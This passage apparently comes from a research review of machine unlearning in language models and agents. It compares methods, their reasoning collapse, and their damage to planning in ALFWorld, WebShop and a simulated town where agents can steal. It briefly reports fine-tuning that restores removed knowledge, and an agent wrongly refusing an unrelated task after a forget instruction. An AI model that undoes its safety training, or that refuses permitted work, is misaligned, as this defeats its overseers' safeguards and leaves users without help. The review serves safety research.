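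The damage probably also depends on how closely the test resembles the forget set, as with the factual losses in *RippleBench*. Questions about a remembered person look almost the same as questions about a forgotten one, whereas a competition problem in mathematics looks nothing like virology. The measures could also give different results for the same response. If a model reaches the right answer through a faulty step, an exam would count the response as a success and RCR would count it as a failure.

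I think both results are probably correct for what they measured. R2MU can leave reasoning about distant topics almost intact if the retain set includes some reasoning, while severely damaging reasoning about topics close to the forgotten material. This would be a problem for unlearning crime, since lawful plans resemble criminal ones.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their method, R-MUSE, needed explicit protection for reasoning. R-MUSE changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It finds the directions that separate step-by-step solutions from short answers, then avoids changing activations along them. When they removed this safeguard in a test on Qwen, RCR fell noticeably and accuracy on the remembered people dropped from 54.0% to 34.0%. They had also removed the check that limits the intervention to relevant questions, so the drops might mean that the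 directions for forgetting and reasoning overlap, or only that the method was acting on every question.

### Measuring reasoning collapse

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured incoherent reasoning directly. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) call it reasoning collapse. The model produces repetitive, incoherent or cut-off text, often without closing its reasoning trace, and so gives no valid answer. They tested five earlier unlearning methods on the invented authors in R-TOFU. A judge model then classified each response that didn't leak the targeted information as a made-up answer, a coherent refusal or a collapse.

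Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, used an automatic check instead. A response fails if any of these is true:

- The marker that closes the trace is missing.
- The trace has fewer than 20 tokens, or the answer has fewer than two.
- More than 40% of its four-token sequences are repeats.
- More than 10% of its characters are malformed.

The table gives the rates for the 8B model. The first three columns of figures are collapse rates from Maccoby and Wang for forget sets of three sizes, and the last two are failure rates from Yan and colleagues.

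| Method | Authors, 1% | Authors, 5% | Authors, 10% | Authors, 1% (automatic check) | Harmful requests (automatic check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.7% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 23% | 23% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 50% | 40% |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% | 22% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 7.4% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 25% | 0% |
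| R2MU | 95.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 95% | 88% |

The two studies agree about R2MU but about little else, partly because Maccoby and Wang left out responses that leaked. With the smallest forget set, gradient ascent stopped 15 of 40 responses from leaking, and seven of those 15 collapsed. The collapse rate is 46.7% of the responses they counted but 17.5% of all responses. R2MU's rates hardly change when leaked responses are included, because almost none of its responses leaked.

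Their judge also received only the final answer, and an empty answer counted as a collapse. A model that reasoned sensibly but reached the length limit before answering would therefore be counted the same way as one that wrote gibberish.

Maccoby and Wang showed that the original R-TOFU scores can improve when a model's reasoning collapses into meaningless text. The scores partly measure how little a trace resembles the one the model should forget, and meaningless text resembles it least. In one case, R2MU's trace contained only full stops and commas but got a better forgetting score than a coherent refusal. With the largest forget set, R2MU's traces scored better than REDaCT's on these similarity measures for 385 of 400 questions, although hardly any of REDaCT's traces leaked.

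### Two ways to avoid collapse

REDaCT edits the reasoning trace and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence for material the model is supposed to have forgotten. At the first leak, REDaCT cuts the trace and inserts a short series of learned vectors, which steer the model towards saying that it doesn't know. The classifier then checks the new text.

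After REDaCT, no answers about the invented authors leaked and no responses collapsed. A combined usefulness score, covering other invented authors, real authors and general facts, was 0.79 before unlearning, between 0.77 and 0.79 after REDaCT, and between 0.55 and 0.59 after R2MU. On a second model, with seven billion parameters, no responses collapsed after REDaCT, but 90.7% of the responses that didn't leak collapsed after R2MU.

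REDaCT only suppresses the forgotten material. It also avoids collapse by ending the reasoning early. In one example, the model restates the question and then says it doesn't know. This is fine for a question about an author, but an agent still has to choose an action. If the town resident started to consider theft and the software cut its trace there, the resident might refuse to continue instead of working out how to earn credits. Maccoby and Wang did not test reasoning on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.

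GUARD changes the model's weights. Yan and colleagues collect the model's own leaking or harmful responses and have another model rewrite them as natural reasoning that ends in a refusal. They then learn a short sequence of vectors that makes the original model respond this way, and train the model to do the same without the vectors.

To grade the results, they defined the natural forgetting response score (NFRS):

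$$\mathrm{NFRS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,\frac{s_i+u_i}{2}$$

$g_i$ is 1 if response *i* passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails. A judge model rates the response from 1 to 5 for natural reasoning ($s_i$) and for the absence of made-up facts ($u_i$). In the 8B model, GUARD scored 0.92 with the smallest set of authors and 0.89 with harmful requests, while R2MU scored 0.02 and 0.35.

Some of these figures are doubtful. If 88% of R2MU's responses to harmful requests failed the check, its score can't be above 0.12, so the published 0.35 seems to have been calculated without it. GUARD's two scores are also identical to those Yan and colleagues report in an appendix for the rewritten responses used as training targets, so the main results may describe the targets instead of the trained model. Three judge models separately scored outputs from the author experiment between 0.85 and 0.90,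 so GUARD's real score there is probably still high.

In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) propose replacing the forgotten reasoning with a different line of reasoning. The original model generates a false answer and a logical path to it, and training makes the model prefer this to its current output. The model keeps practising multi-step reasoning even on forgotten topics, which might help preserve the skill. But NFRS would penalise the result as a made-up fact, and a confident, well-organised plan based on a false fact could be more dangerous to a resident than an admission of ignorance.

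### Incoherent reasoning and worse reasoning

An unlearned model can fail at reasoning in two ways. Its chain of thought may turn into gibberish or never end, or it may stay readable but contain more mistakes. In the town, a resident with the first problem repeats "wait" until its energy runs out, while a resident with the second writes a clear plan to recharge on Friday even though its energy will last only until Thursday.

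Worse reasoning is better evidence about shared skills than collapsed reasoning, because a model that had lost part of a shared skill should make the same kind of mistake in lawful plans. Collapse on forgotten topics mostly reflects the unlearning method. R2MU scrambles the activations on reasoning traces about those topics, which would ruin any skill the traces required, whether or not lawful tasks also used it. Collapse on lawful plans would be more relevant, because it would suggest that the model represents them much like criminal ones. It still wouldn't show that the planning skill was gone, since the same model might plan well when nothing triggered the collapse.

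The published scores sometimes let us tell the two apart. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that finished its reasoning and guessed would get about 25%. The smaller R2MU model without the mathematics term got 0%, so it almost certainly gave no usable answers. Wang and colleagues also found a score of 0% for the larger model after NPO.

RMU's effect on the larger model is harder to interpret. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 93.8% to 72.9%. It may have reasoned worse on many problems, but the score would be about the same if 22% of its traces had collapsed and the rest were as good as before.

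Yan and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence of worse reasoning on unrelated tasks. They tested the 8B model on MATH-500, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning puzzles, some of which involve ordering things or tracking changes, as planning does.

| Method | MATH-500, authors | BIG-Bench Hard, authors | GPQA, authors | MATH-500, harmful requests | BIG-Bench Hard, harmful requests | GPQA, harmful requests |
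|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 52% | 37% | 55% | 52% | 37% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 46% | 36% | 48% | 22% | 22% |
| Gradient difference | 41% | 39% | 32% | 52% | 23% | 23% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 47% | 56% | 31% | 50% | 26% | 27% |
| R2MU | 47% | 40% | 30% | 47% | 40% | 30% |
| GUARD | 53% | 54% | 34% | 54% | 56% | 33% |

Forgetting invented authors made the model worse at mathematics, although the two share no subject matter. With most methods, forgetting harmful responses hurt mathematics less, but with the first three in the table it at least halved the puzzle score. The models could still solve nearly as many mathematics problems as before, so they could still reason coherently to some extent. One might expect this pattern if harmful requests and everyday puzzles share skills that competition mathematics uses less.

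This evidence is far from proof, though. The models might have refused more of the puzzles or answered them in the wrong format, and Yan and colleagues don't separate these cases from mistakes in reasoning. R2MU's scores are also identical after two different unlearning tasks, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. The original model solved only 55% of the MATH-500 problems in Yan and colleagues' tests, compared with 86% when Wang and colleagues tested it. A tighter limit on response length could explain that gap, and it would also make a model that just wrote longer traces look worse at reasoning.

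GUARD's average score on the three tests stayed within about a point of the original model's, so unlearning these responses doesn't have to damage reasoning this much. But GUARD trains the model to refuse, so it may only suppress the harmful ability.

Researchers could distinguish the two failures by giving the original and unlearned models the same problems and counting unfinished traces, refusals and wrong answers separately. They should compare accuracy only on problems that both models finished, because an unlearned model may finish mostly the easy ones. For wrong answers, they could mark the first faulty step and check whether it involves timing, quantities or predicting other people. If those mistakes increased on lawful tasks by more than they do after unlearning an unrelated topic, that would be good evidence that the model had lost part of a shared skill.

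## Losses in long-horizon planning

Shi and Wang provide the closest evidence on whether unlearning damages long-horizon planning. They made agents forget sequences of actions from housework and online shopping, then counted the tasks the agents could still complete. So the experiments test planning, but not the effect of unlearning crime.

### Unlearning one kind of housework

ALFWorld is a text-based household simulation in which the agent writes brief reasoning before picking each action from a list. To put an alarm clock on a desk, for example, an agent might check a drawer, find the clock on a dresser, take it to the desk and put it down.

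Shi and Wang used 3,553 tasks of six types. Three types require the agent to find an object, clean, heat or cool it (using a sink, microwave or fridge), and then put it somewhere else. The other three require it to move one object, move two, or look at an object under a lamp.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had already received extra training on ALFWorld. One experiment tried to make it unlearn all 650 cleaning tasks, using a forget set with one recorded sequence of actions, or trajectory, per task. For gradient ascent and NPO, the researchers split each trajectory into steps, so each training example contained the history up to one step and the model's reasoning and action at that step. The retain set contained trajectories from the other five task types, and its loss had ten times the weight of the forget loss.

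The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, averaged over five attempts per task. Exact match is the share of attempts that repeat the forgotten trajectory action for action. Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the target tasks, then on all other tasks. GiRPO is the researchers' own method.

| Target | Original model | Gradient ascent | NPO | GiRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
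| Cleaning | 91.5% / 87.3% | 0.9% / 76.6% | 1.2% / 85.6% | 88.4% / 88.5% |
| Heating | 91.1% / 87.6% | 52.9% / 86.8% | 1.9% / 85.0% | 87.6% / 87.1% |
| Cooling | 83.7% / 88.8% | 2.2% / 83.8% | 2.4% / 88.0% | 86.5% / 88.8% |
| 100 household tasks of mixed types | 82.0% / 88.2% | 83.0% / 86.9% | 75.1% / 77.0% | 87.0% / 88.6% |
| 100 shopping tasks | 68.1% / 63.6% | 54.5% / 48.8% | 58.7% / 55.3% | 76.2% / 66.6% |

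When cleaning was the unlearning target, gradient ascent and NPO almost eliminated the agent's ability to clean. But after NPO the agent completed nearly as many of the other household tasks as before, and after gradient ascent it completed more than three quarters of them.

Cleaning an apple and heating one differ in only a step or two. Both require the agent to search for the apple, carry it to the right appliance and remember to put it away afterward. After NPO, the agent failed at cleaning, but its success on heating rose slightly, from 91.1% to 93.3%. Heating would have failed too if NPO had destroyed the skills that both tasks require. This is good evidence that an agent can lose the ability to do one kind of task without losing its planning ability across the board.

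The damage to cleaning itself is more worrying. Shi and Wang wanted the agent to forget particular routes to a clean apple and find others, but it also lost the harmless goal of cleaning the apple. If a forget set contained many ways to get credits by stealing, a resident of the simulated town might likewise lose the ability to get credits at all.

The NPO result looks more hopeful if the model treats theft and pitching for a grant as different types of task. It would then be close to what a developer wants, with theft gone and pitching nearly intact. That depends on whether the model groups tasks by their goal or by their method, which these experiments don't test.

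The success rate also doesn't distinguish bad planning from unavailable actions or gibberish.

### How far the retain set protected other tasks

The other household tasks were strongly protected during unlearning because the retain set contained trajectories from them. The agent practised these tasks throughout the unlearning, and the researchers then tested it on the same tasks. A developer couldn't provide this practice for every lawful plan that a resident might need.

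Further runs with cleaning as the target show how much this mattered. The retain set for the runs in the table's last column contained only alternative trajectories for the cleaning tasks.

| Task type | Original | Gradient ascent, retain weight 1 | Gradient ascent, retain weight 10 | NPO, other types retained | NPO, only cleaning retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning (target) | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 87.9% |
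| Heating | 91.1% | 6.8% | 73.2% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Cooling | 83.7% | 5.4% | 63.2% | 77.3% | 63.6% |
| Moving one object | 96.1% | 80.5% | 91.8% | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Moving two objects | 83.9% | 21.5% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| Looking under a lamp | 74.4% | 17.2% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% |

With a retain weight of 1, gradient ascent cut the agent's average success on the five untargeted types of housework, weighted by the number of tasks, from 87% to about 32%. The agent kept most of its ability only on the simplest type, moving one object. Unlearning aimed at cleaning could therefore also damage the ability to heat and cool things, which survived in the main experiment largely because the retain term was strong.

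The pattern was clearer at a weight of 10. Heating and cooling, the tasks most like cleaning, lost 18 and 20 points, while the other three types lost between 4 and 9. Shared representations would produce this pattern. Task length is a less likely explanation, since moving two objects also takes many steps but lost only 8.5 points.

NPO fits the pattern less well. When the retain set contained only cleaning, success on cooling fell by 20 points but success on heating didn't fall, although the two tasks have the same structure. Something more specific than the order of the steps must have been involved, perhaps the objects or rooms that cooling and cleaning tasks shared.

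The same run shows that the near-total loss of cleaning was avoidable. When the model could practise other ways to clean an object, it still completed 87.9% of the cleaning tasks. It also forgot less, repeating the forgotten trajectory in 12.0% of attempts, compared with 0.5% in the main NPO experiment and 33.9% before unlearning. Average success on the unprotected task types fell from 87.3% to about 79.5%. This drop is probably the better estimate of NPO's effect on plans missing from the retain set, though it comes from a run with weaker forgetting.

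### Targets scattered among ordinary tasks

In the mixed experiment, the researchers picked 100 target tasks at random from all six types. Although this forget set had less than a sixth as many tasks as the cleaning set, NPO lowered success on the other 3,453 tasks by 11.2 points, compared with a 1.7-point drop on non-target tasks when cleaning was the target.

This is probably because the targets shared no feature that set them apart. A model can learn to fail whenever a task mentions cleaning, but it can't easily pick out 100 random errands from thousands of similar ones. NPO lowered success on the targets by only 6.9 points, so it seems to have made the agent somewhat worse at housework in general. Gradient ascent lowered performance on the other tasks by just 1.3 points, but it had hardly worked, since exact matches fell only from 19.0% to 17.0%.

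Crime resembles the mixed targets in that thefts and frauds can occur during shopping, travel or office work. But crimes, unlike random errands, also share a feature, such as overriding somebody's wishes. If a model represented this feature clearly, the damage from unlearning might stay confined to crime, as it did with cleaning.

Shi and Wang found a similar spread of damage in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options and buys. A typical request is for a brown machine-washable shirt in a certain size for under $50. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, again with extra training for the task. They made it unlearn trajectories for 100 of 1,000 requests.

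Gradient ascent lowered success on the untargeted requests from 63.6% to 48.8%, and NPO lowered it to 55.3%. Yet NPO caused very little forgetting, with exact matches falling only from 19.4% to 16.9%. Raising the retain weight preserved more shopping ability but made both methods forget less, and no weight tested gave good results on both forgetting and shopping ability.

### What such losses would do to a longer plan

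These tasks are short compared with life in the simulated town. The published examples take four to six actions, while a resident has to manage its energy for days.

A modest drop in success on short tasks can make a long plan much more likely to fail. Suppose a plan consists of ten errands, each as hard as an average ALFWorld task, and fails if any errand fails. If each errand independently succeeds with probability *p*, the plan succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. The figures below use the success rates on untargeted household tasks as *p*.

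| Experiment | One errand, before and after | Ten errands, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, cleaning as target | 87.3%, 85.6% | 26%, 21% |
| NPO, mixed targets | 88.2%, 77.0% | 28%, 7% |
| Gradient ascent, cleaning as target | 87.3%, 76.6% | 26%, 7% |

An 11-point loss on single errands would therefore make the agent about a quarter as likely to finish the long plan. A real resident can often retry a failed step, which would reduce the effect. But unlearning could also weaken the agent's ability to recover from failure and damage skills that a short errand never tests, such as keeping track of a deadline three days away.

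### How GiRPO penalises a whole sequence

Shi and Wang argue that gradient ascent and NPO fail because they treat a trajectory as separate questions and answers. Their alternative, group-injected relative policy optimisation (GiRPO), builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

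GiRPO adds the forgotten trajectory to the group, as though the agent had just produced it, and makes sure that it ranks last. For a cleaning task, one round works like this:

1. The agent makes *G* attempts at the task and receives a reward $r^l$ for each attempt *l*. In ALFWorld, success earns 10.
2. The software discards any attempt that exactly repeats the forgotten trajectory.
3. It adds the forgotten trajectory, with a reward $r^f$ that is lower than the worst real reward by a margin δ.
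4. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the real rewards only.
5. It gives every trajectory an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training will encourage or discourage its actions.

The reward and the two kinds of advantage are

$$r^f=\min_l r^l-\delta,\qquad \hat A^l=\frac{r^l-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad \hat A^f=\max\left(\frac{r^f-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\,-\lambda\right)$$

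where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and λ limits the penalty. All the actions in a trajectory share its advantage, and training evaluates each action in the light of everything that came before it. On untargeted tasks, a further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed and earn 10, and δ and λ are both 0.1. The forgotten trajectory gets a reward of 9.9. If the software included that reward in the mean and standard deviation, each real attempt would have an advantage of +0.5 and the forgotten one −2.0. Training would then encourage all four real attempts, though none was better than the others, and strongly discourage the forgotten one. If the software instead computes the mean and standard deviation from the real attempts alone, they have an advantage of 0 and the forgotten one −0.1, so the model changes only slightly.

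If one of the four attempts fails and earns nothing, with δ and λ both set to 1, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Each success has an advantage of +0.58, and the failure has −1.73. The forgotten trajectory's advantage would be −1.96, but the limit raises it to −1. Training now encourages the successful ways of cleaning the object and discourages the forgotten one.

This probably explains much of GiRPO's success. Many steps of the forgotten trajectory, such as walking to the sink, also occur in good attempts. If the penalty weakens those steps, some attempts fail. The successful attempts then get a positive advantage, so training strengthens the steps again. NPO in the main experiment had no such correction, because its retain set contained no cleaning tasks.

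When cleaning was the target, GiRPO reduced exact matches from 33.9% to 1.4%, while success was 88.4% on cleaning and 88.5% on the other tasks. The second figure is slightly above the original 87.3%, but GiRPO also trains the agent further. Ordinary GRPO on the untargeted tasks, with no forgetting, raised success to 92.2% on cleaning and 90.6% on the other tasks, so success with GiRPO was about 4 points lower on cleaning and 2 points lower on the others.

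Shi and Wang also looked separately at the 595 forgotten trajectories that had completed their task and the 55 that had failed. After unlearning, the agent succeeded on 92.9% of the tasks it had previously completed and 40% of those it had previously failed. They conclude that forgetting a successful trajectory takes away some of the agent's ability, whereas forgetting a failed one pushes it towards something better. Chance may explain part of both changes, because an agent whose choices vary will fail some tasks it once completed, and complete some it once failed, even without unlearning.

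GiRPO preserves the goal and removes one way of reaching it, which isn't enough to unlearn crime. A language model that compared strategies still rated the new cleaning trajectories 60.5% similar to the forgotten ones, down from 83.0%. A thief treated this way might switch from the kitchen window to the back door. To make a resident honest, a developer would have to define the task as getting credits and also withhold the reward for any new theft the agent tried.

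### Other agents after unlearning

Some other studies from 2026 also measured whether agents could still do their work, though most of the tasks required little planning.

*Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also used ALFWorld, but left the model's weights unchanged. Its method deletes records from the agent's memory and adds an instruction to avoid the forgotten behaviour. A small language model, trained on instructions that worked and ones that didn't, writes the instruction. This is suppression, and it is a useful comparison because it can't damage skills stored in the weights.

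When the agents were told to forget a category of task, such as heating, success on the remaining tasks fell by only one to three percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3. But when the researchers wrote the instruction as Python code, GPT-4o-mini's success fell from 88% to 71%. In one case it refused to put an object in a microwave even though the task didn't involve heating. An agent told to forget theft might similarly avoid visiting its neighbours. Claude made the opposite mistake when it attempted the task of putting a hot mug in a cabinet without recognising that it would have to heat the mug first.

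Shi and Wang tried a version of this approach with instructions that listed 50 forbidden trajectories at a time. Overall success in ALFWorld fell from 88.1% to 76.6%, about as much as success on the untargeted tasks had fallen under gradient ascent. Success can therefore fall this much even when the stored skills are intact.

Agents can also become less efficient without a drop in their success rate. Ye and colleagues had agents collect treasure in a simple grid and told them to forget particular locations. GPT-4o-mini still completed every task but needed 22.4 steps on average instead of 20.1, because it had to go around the forbidden locations. Such a detour does no harm in the grid, but it would use up some of a town resident's energy.

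Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, tested unlearning on models that turn a camera image and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. They removed unwanted responses, such as reaching for the wrong object, and measured success on other tasks. For a seven-billion-parameter model, success was 40% after gradient ascent, 74% after NPO and 78% after their own method, which changes selected layers for vision, language and action in turn. Without the retain term, success with their method fell to 64%.

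Ranjan and Polyzou give no success rate for the original model, so we can't tell how much ability it lost under these methods. They do report a baseline for a related measure, accuracy in predicting the correct movements on retained tasks. It fell by 45 percentage points after gradient ascent, 23 after NPO and 21 after their own method. Even the best method therefore did considerable damage, although picking up a cup depends more on perception and control than on planning. They acknowledge that their tests may not detect failures over longer tasks, where small errors build up.

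*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which tool-using agents completed more tasks after unlearning. The researchers made a model forget facts about famous people, then gave it 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, including an airline-booking system and a spreadsheet program. The original model completed 32 tasks (80.0%), and the model treated with NPO completed 37 (92.5%). After further training to discourage it from looking up what it had forgotten, the agent completed 35 (87.5%). With only 40 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues caution that the test doesn't establish how useful the agents would be in long or open-ended work.

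Unlearning may also affect whether an agent uses a tool. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) made models forget some invented authors and gave them a search tool for questions about the rest. After NPO, a Llama model used the tool on only 48.5% of these questions, compared with over 97% after two other methods. A Qwen model often searched and then gave no answer. The researchers didn't test the original models with the tool, so the results show that the methods differ, but not how much each one changed the models' tool use.

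### No direct test of crime and survival

No published experiment appears to have made a model unlearn crime and then measured its survival reasoning or long-horizon planning. In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues say the studies of unlearning in agents cover learned tool use, coordinated changes to weights and memory, and information that agents can recover from what remains in memory. None of these studies tests whether an agent can sustain itself.

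Existing work studies planning and survival reasoning separately. Tang and colleagues measured how well models plan crimes, but didn't make them unlearn anything. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) studies survival on a grid with scattered sources of energy. Its agents can share energy with neighbours or kill them and take theirs, and even sending a message uses a unit of energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

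A world like that, or *Emergence World*, would suit a direct test. ALFWorld and WebShop can't replace such a test because nothing the agent depends on runs out in them. An agent could lose all ability to judge when to recharge and still get a perfect score.

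## Ways to remove the harm and keep the shared skill

A developer can intervene before training by choosing the training texts, during training by controlling which weights the harmful material updates, or after training by changing the finished model. Earlier interventions tend to be harder to undo, but they require the developer to decide sooner which texts to classify as crime.

### Filtering the training data

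In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data for some of them. They used another language model to extract a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter of two filters dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training data. The milder filter worked the same way until the final phase of training, when it sent documents with two or more terms to a small classifier and dropped only those labeled hazardous.

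Filtering did no noticeable harm to other abilities. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge outside biology, physical common sense, and choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday activity. The last task takes some sense of what comes next, but none of the tests required the models to produce a plan.

The main benefit of filtering is that its effect lasts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

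Filtering the training data fails when the prompt supplies the information that was removed. On a test of 1,000 questions about biology papers, models trained on filtered data did well when given the relevant abstract. In *Emergence World*, the residents' instructions describe the tool for stealing, so a resident that had never read about theft would still have everything it needed to steal.

Crime would be much harder to filter out than hazardous biology. Few words identify a text about theft as clearly as "pathogen" identifies one about disease, and crime appears in histories, news reports, novels and children's stories. Even the biology classifier had a precision of only 44% when it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering*). An equally imprecise crime filter would discard many lawful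 plans, along with much of what people have written about guarding against thieves.

Filtering may also be the wrong way to remove a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents. It may not work for tendencies such as toxicity, which take no special knowledge and which a model may have to understand in order to avoid. Stealing seems closer to toxicity than to precise knowledge, because a model can work out for itself that a neighbour's credits would pay for a recharge.

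Filtering would also be easier to reverse for crime, because an attacker could train the model on crime novels, which are available in any library. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to delete a subject from a model. Wybitul and colleagues later used it to vary entanglement. The developer labels some of the training text as harmful or harmless. Text labelled harmful changes only a small reserved part of the network, and the network processes text labelled harmless with that part switched off. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. When training ends, the software sets the reserved weights to zero.

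This method handles unlabelled text better than filtering does, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the part reserved for Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the whole network would have trained on all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

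They then used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one also without those on medicine, chemistry and environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology than either filter, but it made training about 5% less efficient on general knowledge. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning after masking or the broad filter, 325 after the narrow filter and 50 after RMU.

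This design might preserve planning well. The rest of the network trains on harmless text with the reserved part switched off, so it can't rely on that part to put steps in order. Planning skills learned from recipes and travel guides should therefore survive the deletion of whatever the model learned from text about heists. The protection is partial, because the Wikipedia model trained this way on only a tenth of the articles outside biology. The rest of those articles trained all the weights together, so some general skill could have ended up in the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well small models predict text, so the effect on planning is unknown.

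Masking also suits crime better than filtering does, because the developer doesn't have to find every crime story. But the tendency that draws unlabelled crime into the reserved part might also draw in harmless text that resembles it, such as an account of a siege or a surprise party. Deleting that part would then remove what the model learned from the harmless text too.

One training run produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the full model to trusted users, such as medical researchers. Comparing the two models would also help measure collateral loss, because they differ only in the reserved weights.

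### Protecting the activations of lawful uses

Most developers start with a finished model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Niccolò Ronchetti, tries to protect lawful uses by limiting what a change to the weights can respond to. The method first runs 2,076 harmless questions from *ConceptGuard* through the model. At each layer it will change, it finds the directions that account for 95% of the squared length of the activations. If *V* is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the method replaces any change to the weights, Δ*W*, with

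$$\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of activations as it is. The bracket strips the protected directions out of the incoming activations before Δ*W* acts on them. An activation made up entirely of protected directions therefore produces exactly the same output as before. For the harmless questions used to find the directions, at most 5% of the squared length, on average, is exposed to the change.

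Suppose a layer receives only two numbers, and harmless texts use only the first. If a text about a burglary produces (3, 1), unlearning can alter what the layer does with the 1 but not what it does with the 3. This is ideal if the 3 represents the timing of the plan and the 1 the intention to steal. If the 3 represents both, the method can't remove the intention.

The protected directions usually leave plenty of room for a change, taking up 8% of the available dimensions on average in the last quarter of the layers. In four models with three or four billion parameters, Ronchetti trained small sets of extra weights in these layers by gradient ascent on texts about hacking. The table gives results before and after this training. The first column covers harmful *ConceptGuard* requests, and the second covers WMDP's multiple-choice questions on hacking.

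| Model | Harmful requests answered | Hacking questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen gave far fewer harmful answers but still knew nearly all the facts, so the method had mostly taught it to refuse. Ronchetti accepts this interpretation. SmolLM3 had hardly ever refused before, and it still rarely refused afterward. Only Granite lost much of its hacking knowledge, but its general knowledge also fell by 20 points. Protecting 99% of the squared length instead of 95% brought Granite's MMLU score back up to 43.3% but also raised its hacking score to 33.3%.

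All four models still answered nearly every harmless question, but the measure records only whether a model complied, not the quality of its answer. In a further test, a version of Qwen trained without the protection also showed no loss on this measure, so the measure can't show that the protection kept the models answering. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU or NPO, or test planning or long chains of reasoning.

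### Finding the weights that store the harm

Several methods try to limit damage by locating the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and changing only those. It is hard to check whether they find the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the information would be stored. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups, and training on text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The forget set came from three of the groups and the retain set from the other three.

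After unlearning, the researchers scored each weight by how much it had changed, or by similar signs that the method had targeted it. They then calculated how often a weight that stored the forgotten details scored higher than one that didn't. Random changes would give 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO did best of the three existing methods, with 0.515. Two of the three were designed to locate the knowledge before removing it. SimNPO still made the model forget well, so a test of outputs alone would have missed that its choice of weights was barely better than random.

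Boglioni and colleagues then specified which weights to change when using a simple method, gradient ascent with a retain term. This method scored 0.915, removed the target information about as well as SimNPO and did less harm to general ability. It also resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses when the researchers tried to recover them by fine-tuning the model on other people's details, though SimNPO was equally resistant to recovery of phone and licence numbers.

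This is good evidence that precise unlearning would work if the two kinds of material occupied different weights and the developer knew which weights to change. The experiment guaranteed both conditions. If a model uses the same weights to time a burglary and an errand, removing the first ability this way would damage the second, even if the developer knew exactly which weights were involved. Boglioni and colleagues also warn that ordinary models may not store memories in one place.

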